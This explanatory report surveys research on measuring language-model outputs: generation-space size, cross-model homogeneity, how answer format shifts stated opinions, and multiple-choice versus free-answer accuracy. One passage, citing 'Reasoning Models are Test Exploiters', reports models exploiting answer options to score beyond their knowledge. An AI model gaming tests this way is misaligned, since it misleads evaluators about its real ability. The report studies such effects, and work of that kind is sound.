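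| EigenScore, original version | The model's internal state at one token | 0.49–0.57 | 0.52 |
| EigenScore, averaged over tokens and layers | The model's internal states | 0.59–0.72 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore, with a separate embedding model | Text only | 0.59–0.75 | 0.65 |

The best result was 0.75, which means one pair in four was ranked incorrectly. Several standard measures did no better than chance, and perplexity ranked most of Mistral-7B's pairs incorrectly. The text-only measures did well, and the version of EigenScore with the highest mean can be used without access to a model's probabilities.

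Semantic entropy's poor result may be partly due to the small samples. Ten emails on any subject will probably have ten different meanings, and ten emails about jobs may too. Grouping the emails by meaning would then give 3.32 bits for both prompts, the maximum for ten samples, even though the first prompt allows a much larger range of emails. EigenScore can still distinguish the prompts because the job emails lie closer together. In tests on the complement pairs, the measures improved as the sample size increased to 20, then levelled off.

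#### The assumption behind the scores

The tasks' acceptable sets can be ordered by size using logic, but the measures are supposed to estimate the size of the model's generation space. Yu and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the sizes are close: |G<sub>m</sub>(p)| ≈ |G<sub>t</sub>(p)|. This assumption is awkward because their paper starts from the premise that models often get the size wrong. If a model wrote the same job application whether the prompt asked for any email or for one about jobs, an accurate measure would give both prompts the same value, which would count as an error on GSSBench.

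The random-choice pairs can be checked directly because the model's scores for the listed options are visible. The paper describes these scores as uniform for two options and relatively uniform for ten. However, in one of its examples the scores for "scooter" and "helicopter" are 22.41 and 25.83, which softmax converts to probabilities of 3% and 97%. The effective number of options is then 1.15 instead of 2, and for a list of ten vehicles it is about 4.2 instead of 10. The longer list still has the higher value, so GSSBench would count this pair as correct even though both values are far below the number of options listed.

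Much of the benchmark would need only the weaker assumption that a model usually has more responses to choose from when the task allows more. I find this plausible for broad contrasts, such as comparing a poem about the moon with anything else, but less so when the only change is one detail added to a prompt for an email.

The assumption is a bigger problem when the researchers use the same scores to rank models. Qwen3-0.6B outperformed the much larger Qwen3-8B on seven of the eight measures. They take this as evidence that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. But the measures may also work less well on the larger model, and GSSBench cannot distinguish between these explanations.

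Yu and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the order of the pairs, using 1,740 prompts that an earlier study had labelled by whether they needed clarification. Semantic entropy was higher on average for ambiguous prompts in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Only EigenScore with a separate embedding model showed a significant difference in all five. This supports the idea that the score is related to how many ways a model could respond. But the scores of ambiguous and clear prompts overlapped a lot. With Llama-8B, a simple cutoff on the score identified ambiguous prompts with 56% accuracy, about the same as asking GPT-4o to classify them. The office could use the score to compare two ways of phrasing a question across many complaints, but could not rely on it to decide whether a particular complaint needs a follow-up question.

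### When different models write the same thing

All of these measures describe one model at a time. If the office bought a second model to get a wider range of drafts, it would also need to know how much the two models' drafts overlap.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this with prompts from real users. They started from 37,426 short English queries to GPT-4 and had GPT-4o separate those with many valid answers from those with one. Their collection, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. Of the open-ended queries, 58.0% fall under creative writing, the largest category, and 15.2% ask for ideas (a query can belong to several categories).

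The researchers then sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's replies to the same query exceeded 0.8. Similarity between different models was nearly as high, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers to the same prompt would be. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the range for randomly paired replies, but they acknowledge that this is only a reference for the scale. Replies to unrelated prompts have almost nothing in common, whereas two metaphors about time share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ.

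In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison by searching the original replies for pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. They identified these pairs in two separate ways, by grouping embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

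The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a query asking for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the replies from 25 models form two regions, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new replies from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies and a weaver in 13.6%, which made the weaver less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The replies contained one dominant idea and many rare ones, most of which the plot did not show.

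These labels also show how much an effective number can depend on which replies are counted. Over all the comparisons in the 750 replies, the effective number of ideas was 6.2, but 132 of those replies listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86. Both figures are valid, but the first includes the variety a user sees within one list, while the second measures only the variety across users who each receive one metaphor, most of whom will get the river.

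#### How much variety a task needs

People like the river metaphor too, so a model that uses it often may be copying human habits accurately. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The evidence therefore shows that models concentrate on a few ideas, but not that they do so more than people would.

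For some tasks, concentration is desirable. For example, residents with the same complaint should get the same decision. But if the office asked for ideas for using an empty lot, fifty versions of a community garden would be a poor result. The same EigenScore could therefore be good in one case and bad in the other, so the office has to decide whether it wants similar or varied outputs before it measures anything.

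Even where variety is welcome, a measure of it can rise without a clear gain in ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Within each model, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings spread rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. The effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but the share of replies that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, so part of the extra spread may have come from unusual language. EigenScore may have the same problem, because it also measures the spread of embeddings.

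More variety can lower quality. When Yu and colleagues raised a model's temperature from 1 to 3 on creative prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.184 to 0.349, but the average score from a model trained to predict human preferences fell from 0.114 to 0.084. Training the model to favor good responses that differed from the rest raised diversity to 0.320 without lowering that score, compared with the original model at temperature 1.

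Automatic quality scores can be less reliable on open-ended tasks. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, and people often disagreed about which reply was better. Scores from language models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less well when replies were of similar quality or people disagreed. A judge that picks the "best" of ten draft letters may therefore favour the same one every time, even when several are equally good, and so remove variety that the drafts contained.

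### What a sample leaves out

Suppose one letter in 1,000 promises a refund the city does not owe. A sample of 50 letters has a 95% chance of containing no such letters. The office would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it sent 1,000 letters a week, it would make such a promise about once a week.

A larger sample is more likely to include the letter, but finding it barely changes the entropy. An output with a probability of 0.001 contributes only about 0.01 bits. So even a perfect estimate of the generation space could look the same with or without the false promise.

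Sampling settings can remove rare outputs altogether. *LLM Probability Concentration* estimates branching factors mostly from samples restricted, at each step, to the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. Even with this restriction, the estimate rose as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64, and the researchers advise reading the absolute values as lower bounds. An office using different settings for its model would have to measure again.

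Token probabilities would reveal some alternatives without thousands of samples. If a model writes "5 March" but gave the token "3" a 30% probability, a developer can see the competing date from a single reply. But OpenAI and Anthropic withhold these probabilities, and the averaged version of EigenScore requires internal states, so in practice it works only on models with open weights. For most commercial models, the office can only collect replies and compare their text.

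Like the bit count, these measures do not reflect the consequences of an output, and neither more samples nor full access to the model would change that. If nine of ten letters only apologize for the double charge and the tenth also promises the resident free parking for life, the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. It would be the same if the tenth letter replaced that promise, which would cost the city money, with a harmless paragraph about the history of the parking department. EigenScore may well be higher for the history paragraph, since it strays further from the subject.

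## Experiments on opinions and values: fixed options against free text

Repeated sampling shows how much a model's replies vary within one format. The complaints office also needs to know whether a model that labels a claim fraudulent would also call it fraudulent in a letter. Most experiments on this use political and moral questions. These have no agreed answer, so researchers can check whether a model's position changes with the format without deciding which position is correct.

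### Sixty-two propositions

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on two scales, one from left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model choose exactly one option. Röttger and colleagues objected that an answer a model gives only when forced to choose is weak evidence of its opinions or values.

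To test the effect of this pressure, the researchers gave ten models every proposition and the four options, using five prompts of increasing forcefulness. The first only asked for the model's opinion. The second told the model to answer only with the label, and the third added that it had to pick one of the four options. The fourth added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't comply, and the fifth that the user's grandmother would also die.

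When the models were not forced to choose an option, four of the ten gave no valid answer to any proposition, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer. Even the model with the highest rate, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only 75.8% of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95% the model emphasized that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were refusals. In 63% it argued for both sides, and in 22% for one side. Most of these replies therefore contained arguments that the questionnaire's fixed options could not record.

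Forcing models to choose an option worked unevenly. The two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers at any level of pressure. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt threatened consequences, while one Mistral version complied every time. A political ranking of these models would therefore partly reflect how they respond to pressure.

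For the free-text test, Röttger and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which had given the most valid answers. They used ten prompts to request writing, such as a blog post, about each proposition, and GPT-4 labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the free-text prompts. Mistral 7B did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

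That last detail makes it harder to interpret the result as a change in politics. The free-text answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. But a model that tends to agree with a questionnaire's propositions, whatever they are, and to disagree when it writes an essay would also appear to change its politics. The direction of the apparent change would depend on the wording of the test's propositions.

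The experiment also varied openness only in part. The free-text prompts removed the list of options but still told the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The multiple-choice prompts in this comparison included the threat of job loss, and the free-text prompts asked for a piece of public writing, so the type of pressure and the setting changed along with the format. Neither condition left the model free to argue both sides, which it most often did when it was not forced to choose. The tests also date from January 2024, and developers have since replaced these models several times. The study is good evidence that a format effect of this size can occur, but not of how large the effect is today.

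Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers rephrased the question in ten ways (asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", for example), GPT-3.5 gave contradictory multiple-choice answers on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. In free text, the numbers were 13 and 10. Two conflicting answers out of ten were enough to count as a contradiction, which is a looser criterion than the one for comparing formats. Still, a researcher who used only one wording in each format could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of openness.

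### Restricting rights, on a scale and in prose

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In one, everyone who finishes their education must do three months of national service. Models responded either with a number from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or with a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. Unlike the Political Compass Test, this scale has a neutral midpoint.

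The format affected some models much more than others. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were distributed quite differently in the two formats in all eight languages tested, while Qwen 2.5 72B's were distributed similarly.

The researchers also compared eleven models with four people on 20 of the English scenarios. No model differed significantly from the people on the scale, but nine did in free text. In the results table, eight of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the people did (seven, according to the paper's text), and Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed them less. The researchers take this as a sign that models that look well calibrated in constrained tests may diverge in more natural use.

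The jump from none to nine exaggerates the change, as the sizes of the gaps show.

| Model | Gap from human average, scale | Gap from human average, free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.388 | +0.278 (significant) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.338 | +0.298 (significant) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.238 | +0.848 (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.138 | −0.603 (significant) |
| Average of all eleven | +0.224 | +0.287 |
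| Average of all eleven, ignoring direction | 0.224 | 0.439 |

Mistral Medium 3 and GPT-3.5 had smaller gaps from the people in free text than on the scale, yet only their free-text gaps were statistically significant. Noise may explain this, because the free-text figures average five sampled replies per scenario, while the scale figures are all consistent with a single whole-number score per scenario, a rougher measurement. If direction is ignored, the average gap was roughly twice as large in free text as on the scale, which is a real difference but a smaller one than the count of significant results suggests.

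The human average is also an unreliable reference point. The four raters were computer science graduate students, and their averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, a wider spread than the gap between any model and the group. One rater strongly endorsed the restriction in eight of the 20 scenarios, and another never did. Pairs of raters gave the same scenario the same score only 21% of the time, and came within one point of each other 60% of the time. The raters also used only the scale, so nobody knows whether their positions would have shifted if they too had written paragraphs.

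In a separate check of the judge, GPT-4.1, two graduate students rated how far 100 of the models' free-text replies endorsed a policy. They gave the same score to 56% of the replies and scores within one point of each other to 95%. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as one student on 80% of replies and the other on 62%, so it agreed exactly with each student more often than they did with each other. But the students often disagreed, and on GPT-4o's replies they gave the same score only 18% of the time.

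The judge's random errors would mostly cancel out in an average, but consistent ones would not. If the judge tended to score "acceptable with safeguards" as endorsement where people would score it as neutral, every model's free-text score would rise, and the result would look like an effect of format. This was much less of a problem for Röttger and colleagues, whose judge matched human labels on at least 99% of replies. But their judge had only three labels to choose from, and the prompts had required a clear stance, which is easier to score than a hedged one.

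### Results that point in other directions

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews studies of forced choice and finds that they disagree even about the direction of its effect.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) concluded that large models, with at least 34 billion parameters, are relatively consistent between multiple-choice and free-text answers. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed answers with the stance of its free-text replies. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when the answers match and about 0.46 when a model switches completely from support to opposition.

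This conflicts with the Political Compass results less than it seems to. GPT-3.5 reversed its position on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 23, so both models could score as fairly consistent on a measure that averages over questions. Moore and colleagues also found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, and their conclusion covers models much larger than Mistral 7B. They had no human baseline for this comparison because their participants answered no open-ended questions.

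Moore and colleagues compared models' answers to related questions on the same topic. Most models were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice, with Llama 2 the only exception. One Japanese-language model was 57% more consistent with fixed options.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the possibility that the multiple-choice answers expressed little opinion to begin with. All the models in the paper favoured whichever option was labelled "A". Averaging over every possible order of the options removes this bias. For example, a model that chooses the first of two options 80% of the time, whatever it is, would choose "yes" 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. After this correction, base models' answers were close to uniformly random.

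The finding is limited to base models, whereas most products use tuned ones. The questions also came from the American Community Survey, which covers matters such as housing and work. A model has no home to describe, so unless it is instructed to imagine one, it has little basis for favoring any answer. The result does show that a lopsided set of answers alone does not establish a preference.

Didenko and colleagues report that Kabir and colleagues, who studied how closely models match particular cultures, found stronger effects without fixed options. This is compatible with Moore and colleagues' findings, since a model can keep roughly the same position in both formats but express it more strongly in one.

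The widest comparison of formats is *STONIC* (2026), which put 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models. Each model rated its endorsement, chose between options in both orders, and responded freely. Didenko and colleagues cite its comparison of two rankings of each model's values, one from a standard questionnaire and one from the model's free-text responses. The median correlation between the two was 0.04, so knowing one ranking barely helped to predict the other. However, the questionnaire differs from the situations in content as well as format, so the correlation cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from openness.

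### What else changes with the format

Removing a list of options also changes several other things, any of which could move the answer.

The clearest is the lack of a neutral option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned every one of them into a preference. (It would also have affected comparisons between stated values and chosen actions.)

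If this were the only problem, adding two options would solve it without free text. Röttger and colleagues doubt that longer lists would be enough, because the neutral replies they read were too varied to fit even a more complete set. The human-rights experiment gives their view some support, since some models' answers differed between formats even though the scale had a midpoint.

Option order can also produce an apparent opinion. *GYROval* uses a forced choice between two options in a fixed order. Didenko and colleagues could identify the position of the answer that raises a model's score in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that always picked the second option would therefore score 91% on those items without considering either answer. The researchers report that a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but they did not keep records of its size or results. They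 plan to repeat part of the test with both orders. Free text avoids this bias when the prompt lists no options.

Questionnaires may also encourage acquiescence, which is survey researchers' term for agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Didenko and colleagues describe a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 tuned models. Many questionnaires include opposing statements, so someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". Scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between 0.61 and 0.81 in models, so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. A similar tendency could explain why every reversal in the Political Compass experiment went from agreement to disagreement.

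#### Reading an answer before the model writes it

Many studies force a choice by comparing the probabilities of the options' first tokens, so the model doesn't write a full answer. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.02, "2" a probability of 0.01, and "As", the start of "As an AI", a probability of 0.9. If the researcher keeps only the two numbers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, "4" gets 67%, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. Samway and colleagues used this method on the scale for models whose probabilities they could obtain, and Moore and colleagues used it for multiple choice. Part of the difference they measured between formats could therefore come from comparing token probabilities in one format with written answers in the other.

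Researchers can separate these effects using simulated surveys, in which they give a model a description of a person and ask it to predict that person's answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer, using ten open-weight models, four surveys of political attitudes and 32 million simulated responses. They checked the predictions against real people's answers to the same questions. The table shows four of the methods. Its first four columns of figures give the improvement over first-token probabilities in F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each answer option equal weight. The last column shows how well each method's answers agreed with one another, on a kappa scale, when the researchers reversed the options or replaced them with letters.

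| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US social attitudes, 2021 | Agreement, models of 32–70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token probabilities | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |
| Constrained choice in JSON | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015 (not significant) | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then constrained choice | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
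| Free text, then classification | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |

First-token probabilities did much worse than every other method, partly because they often produced no valid answer, especially with reasoning models. Models that chose an option under constrained decoding did about as well as models that wrote freely and then classified their own text, and were almost as stable. At least for this task, how researchers extracted a closed answer mattered more than whether the answer was closed.

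That conclusion may not extend to a model's own positions. Predicting how a described voter will answer differs from giving an opinion. The benchmark also consisted of people's closed answers, which may favour methods that end in a closed answer. But the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a gap between first-token probabilities and essays as evidence about openness.

The same experiment offers some evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering, which a model can do when it writes a paragraph. Letting models reason before a constrained choice slightly lowered accuracy in the three voting surveys and raised it in the survey of social attitudes. Two models with built-in reasoning showed no consistent improvement either. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether reasoning often changes a model's position, since a model could change its first answer in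 half of all cases and be right no more often.

### Open questions put to people

Survey researchers have argued about open and closed questions for decades. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, draw on that work to argue that simulations of public opinion should use free text. Open questions can reveal concerns the researcher did not think to list, and they avoid steering respondents towards the researcher's categories. Of 53 simulation studies that Ma and colleagues checked, only 11 included any free text and only four relied mainly on it.

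Research on human respondents doesn't clearly favour open questions. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (Baburajan, de Abreu e Silva and Pereira, 2022) reviews the arguments on both sides. Closed questions without a middle option can push neutral people to take a side, and closed statements encourage acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content. But people skip open questions more often and give vague answers to them, and those answers may reflect how well people write more than what they think.

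Baburajan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned online respondents in the United States to questionnaires about self-driving cars, keeping 3,002 complete responses. One group used five-point scales, another wrote answers in their own words, and a third wrote two answers before using the scales. Software sorted the written answers into topics. The researchers then used each kind of response to predict whether people would choose a self-driving car for their commute, and the scales gave better predictions.

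This could mean that the scales measured attitudes better, or that the software lost much of what people wrote. The groups also differed in education. Of the respondents who only wrote answers, 23.7% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17.3% of those who only used scales. One possible reason is that the researchers removed anyone who wrote fewer than seven words, which would tend to exclude people who dislike writing. That problem doesn't arise with language models, but their prose is just as hard to turn into a score.

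### Is free text closer to a model's real view?

Röttger and colleagues prefer free text because it resembles the way people use language models and allows positions that aren't among the fixed options. They think it is in principle better suited to capturing a model's "true" values. But they warn against general claims based on free text, because changing the wording or the setting still reversed answers.

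These experiments don't show that free text reveals a model's views more accurately than fixed options do. If it did, free-text answers should be more consistent than multiple-choice answers, or better at predicting something else. The evidence on consistency is mixed. GPT-3.5 and Mistral contradicted themselves less often in free text, but Röttger and colleagues suspect that this is because the models disagreed with almost everything in that format. Most of the models that Moore and colleagues tested were less consistent in free text. Free text predicted about as well as constrained choice in simulated surveys, and worse than scales in the experiment on self-driving cars.

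The question also assumes that a model has one view. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a similar assumption, that a model's cultural alignment is a property of the model rather than a product of the test. Samway and colleagues report that Khan and Casper found trivial format changes could move answers more than the cultural differences such studies try to detect. Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested somewhere between a stable persona and a range of possible characters. Some answers stayed the same however the researchers asked, while others resembled draws from a wider distribution.

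This evidence supports treating free text as another test condition, and as the right one when a product writes free text. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which apply only to the setting of the test. For the complaints office, a local claim might be that the model rarely sides with the city in letters about parking charges. That would not show how often the model answers "yes" to a question on a form about whether a claim looks fraudulent, and an essay on fairness in parking enforcement would be weak evidence about either. If the model's position stays the same when the office reverses the options, rewords the question and switches from label to letter, that is much better evidence of a general tendency than anything the model writes in a single format.

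## Experiments on accuracy: answer options, output schemas and free answers

Factual and mathematical questions have right answers, unlike political and moral ones, so researchers can use them to test whether a change of format makes a model more or less accurate. They have found that listing answer options usually raises scores, while requiring an output schema sometimes lowers them.

### What a list of options adds

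A model that knows nothing still picks the right one of four options about a quarter of the time. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With *n* options, its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

A score of 70% on four-option questions therefore implies that *k* is 60%, because the model also guesses right on a quarter of the remaining 40%. With ten options, the same score would imply about 67%.

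The formula doesn't account for anything between knowing the answer and guessing at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer will get half of those questions right by guessing between the other two. If *k* is 60%, it scores 80%, and the corrected estimate of *k* is 73%. A model can also work out a rough answer and take the nearest option, or try each option in an equation until one fits. The complaints office's model can't use any of these methods when a clerk asks for the date of the second charge in a free-text box, because it has no options to choose from.

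A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice item correctly without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on new items.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
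| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (a larger relative of the science test GPQA) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong answers. Blind guesses became less likely to succeed, but the model trained to answer from the options alone did slightly better with ten options than with four, presumably because machine-written wrong answers are easier to recognize. Its scores show how much the options reveal about the answer, which is more than most models use in an ordinary test. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

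Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked for this behaviour in 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They calculated how far a model's multiple-choice accuracy exceeds what its free answers plus lucky guesses would explain:

E = (A<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*n*) − A<sub>FT</sub> × (*n* − 1)/*n*,

where A<sub>MC</sub> is accuracy with options and A<sub>FT</sub> is accuracy in free text. Take a model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. Guessing would lift the 60% to 70%, so E is 0.20, and the options must have helped with the other 20 points in some other way.

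Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without, and the gap was larger still for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models chose the option nearest to an answer they had calculated in only about 23% of the cases they got right with options and wrong without, so this strategy explains little of the gap. Grading may explain part of it, because Raman and colleagues checked free answers with code that looked for a matching number or expression and could have rejected some correct answers.

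Models made large gains from multiple choice when they could reason with the options in view. If a model had to finish its reasoning before seeing the options and then choose with a single token, its multiple-choice performance remained a good guide to its free-text performance.

In another variation, "No other option is correct" replaced the right answer in some questions (a quarter of those with four options). Most models became less accurate, typically by 2 to 15 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the new option in 58% of the questions where it was correct. An "other" category on the complaints form would probably catch some complaints about broken playground swings but miss others.

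### Grading free answers against a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the answer options but keeps grading automatic. The tested model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as the known correct one, which does not require being able to solve the problem.

The first experiment used competition mathematics, where a program can reliably check free answers. The table shows how well several scoring methods agreed with the program, measured by Scott's π, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

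| Scoring method | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as an LLM judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model labels each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

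In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors gave the model credit for questions it could not answer freely. Labelling options separately produced an average accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But its agreement with the program was only 0.43, because it was often wrong about which questions the model could answer.

No program can check free answers to most science and general exam questions, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies from each of two benchmarks by hand. When recent models judged whether replies matched the reference answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without answer options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20% across models, and the best models scored 60%.

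The models' ranking also changed. R1-Distill Llama 70B dropped several places on MMLU-Pro, while some commercial chat models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Someone who chooses a model from a multiple-choice leaderboard could therefore pick one that is worse at writing answers.

Many multiple-choice questions are too vague to answer without the options. Keeping only specific questions with a single right answer removed more than half of the dataset and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. The method suits the clerk's question about the second charge, because the payment record supplies a reference answer, but it doesn't suit a letter, which has no reference to compare it with.

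#### Newer models

Three studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with more recent models. *ORQA* tested professional knowledge with 480 six-option questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* removed the options from GPQA-Diamond. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* used news questions from one day in April 2026. The third column of the table shows the scores with options after applying the guessing formula.

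| Questions and models | With options | Corrected for guessing | Free answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional knowledge, three frontier models | 78–80% | 74–76% | 71–73% |
| Graduate science, average of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| Graduate science, best model | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| News, all chatbots | 86.9% | | 70.2–71.1% |

Guessing accounts for more than half of the gap on professional knowledge and for 11 of the 15 points in the science average. It accounts for only 3 of the 14 points that the best science model lost, which fits Raman and colleagues' finding that stronger models benefit from the options beyond lucky guesses. Vague questions could also explain part of the loss in science. Only 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions were accepted by both of Chandak and colleagues' graders as specific enough and as having a single answer.

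The models in *ORQA* kept the same ranking in both formats, as did the news chatbots. However, three models would do so by chance one time in six, and Chandak and colleagues compared 17, which gives models next to each other in the ranking many more chances to swap places. The loss also varied between models. In the news study it was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini, so no fixed correction can convert a multiple-choice score into a free-text one.

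Options can also mislead a model that would answer correctly without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five commercial models the same questions about audio recordings with and without answer options. In 19% of cases a model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. On one question that called for a summary, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

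A multiple-choice test can also hide the damage done by pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters so that it takes less compute to run. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) measured how much accuracy pruned models lost in each format, as a share of what they could have lost. The loss was 5% when the test scored only the listed options, 10% when models wrote an answer with the candidates in view, and 21% when they wrote one without any candidates.

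### How masking changes the probabilities

When constrained decoding blocks, or masks, the tokens that would break a schema, it also rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one. For an allowed token *s* at step *t*,

P<sub>C</sub>(*s*) = P(*s*)/Z<sub>t</sub>,

where P is the model's own probability and Z<sub>t</sub> is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that step.

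Suppose the complaints model has reached the department field. It gives "Billing" a probability of 0.54, "Parking" 0.36, and 0.10 to words that are not department names. Masking removes the 0.10 and divides the other two probabilities by 0.9, which raises "Billing" to 0.6 and "Parking" to 0.4 and keeps their ratio the same.

When an output spans several tokens, masking can distort the model's preferences, because it checks only whether the next token can still lead to a valid output. For example, the list of departments might include "Billing" and "Street repairs". For one complaint, the model is equally likely to start with "Billing" or "Street", but after "Street" it would write "lighting" 90% of the time and "repairs" only 10%. Because "Street lighting" is not on the list, masking forces the model to continue "Street" with "repairs", so it chooses "Street repairs" half the time. If the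 software instead compared the probabilities of the two complete names, "Street repairs" would have a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. Comparing every complete output is impractical for long texts, so researchers have developed several methods that approximate it.

### The cost of asking for a format

The claim that format constraints harm reasoning goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which tested restrictions to JSON, XML and YAML on several models. According to the summary in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), reasoning got significantly worse, and stricter restrictions did more damage. Much of the later research tried to fix the decoder. But a test that adds both a JSON instruction and a decoding mask changes two things at once, and either could cause the loss.

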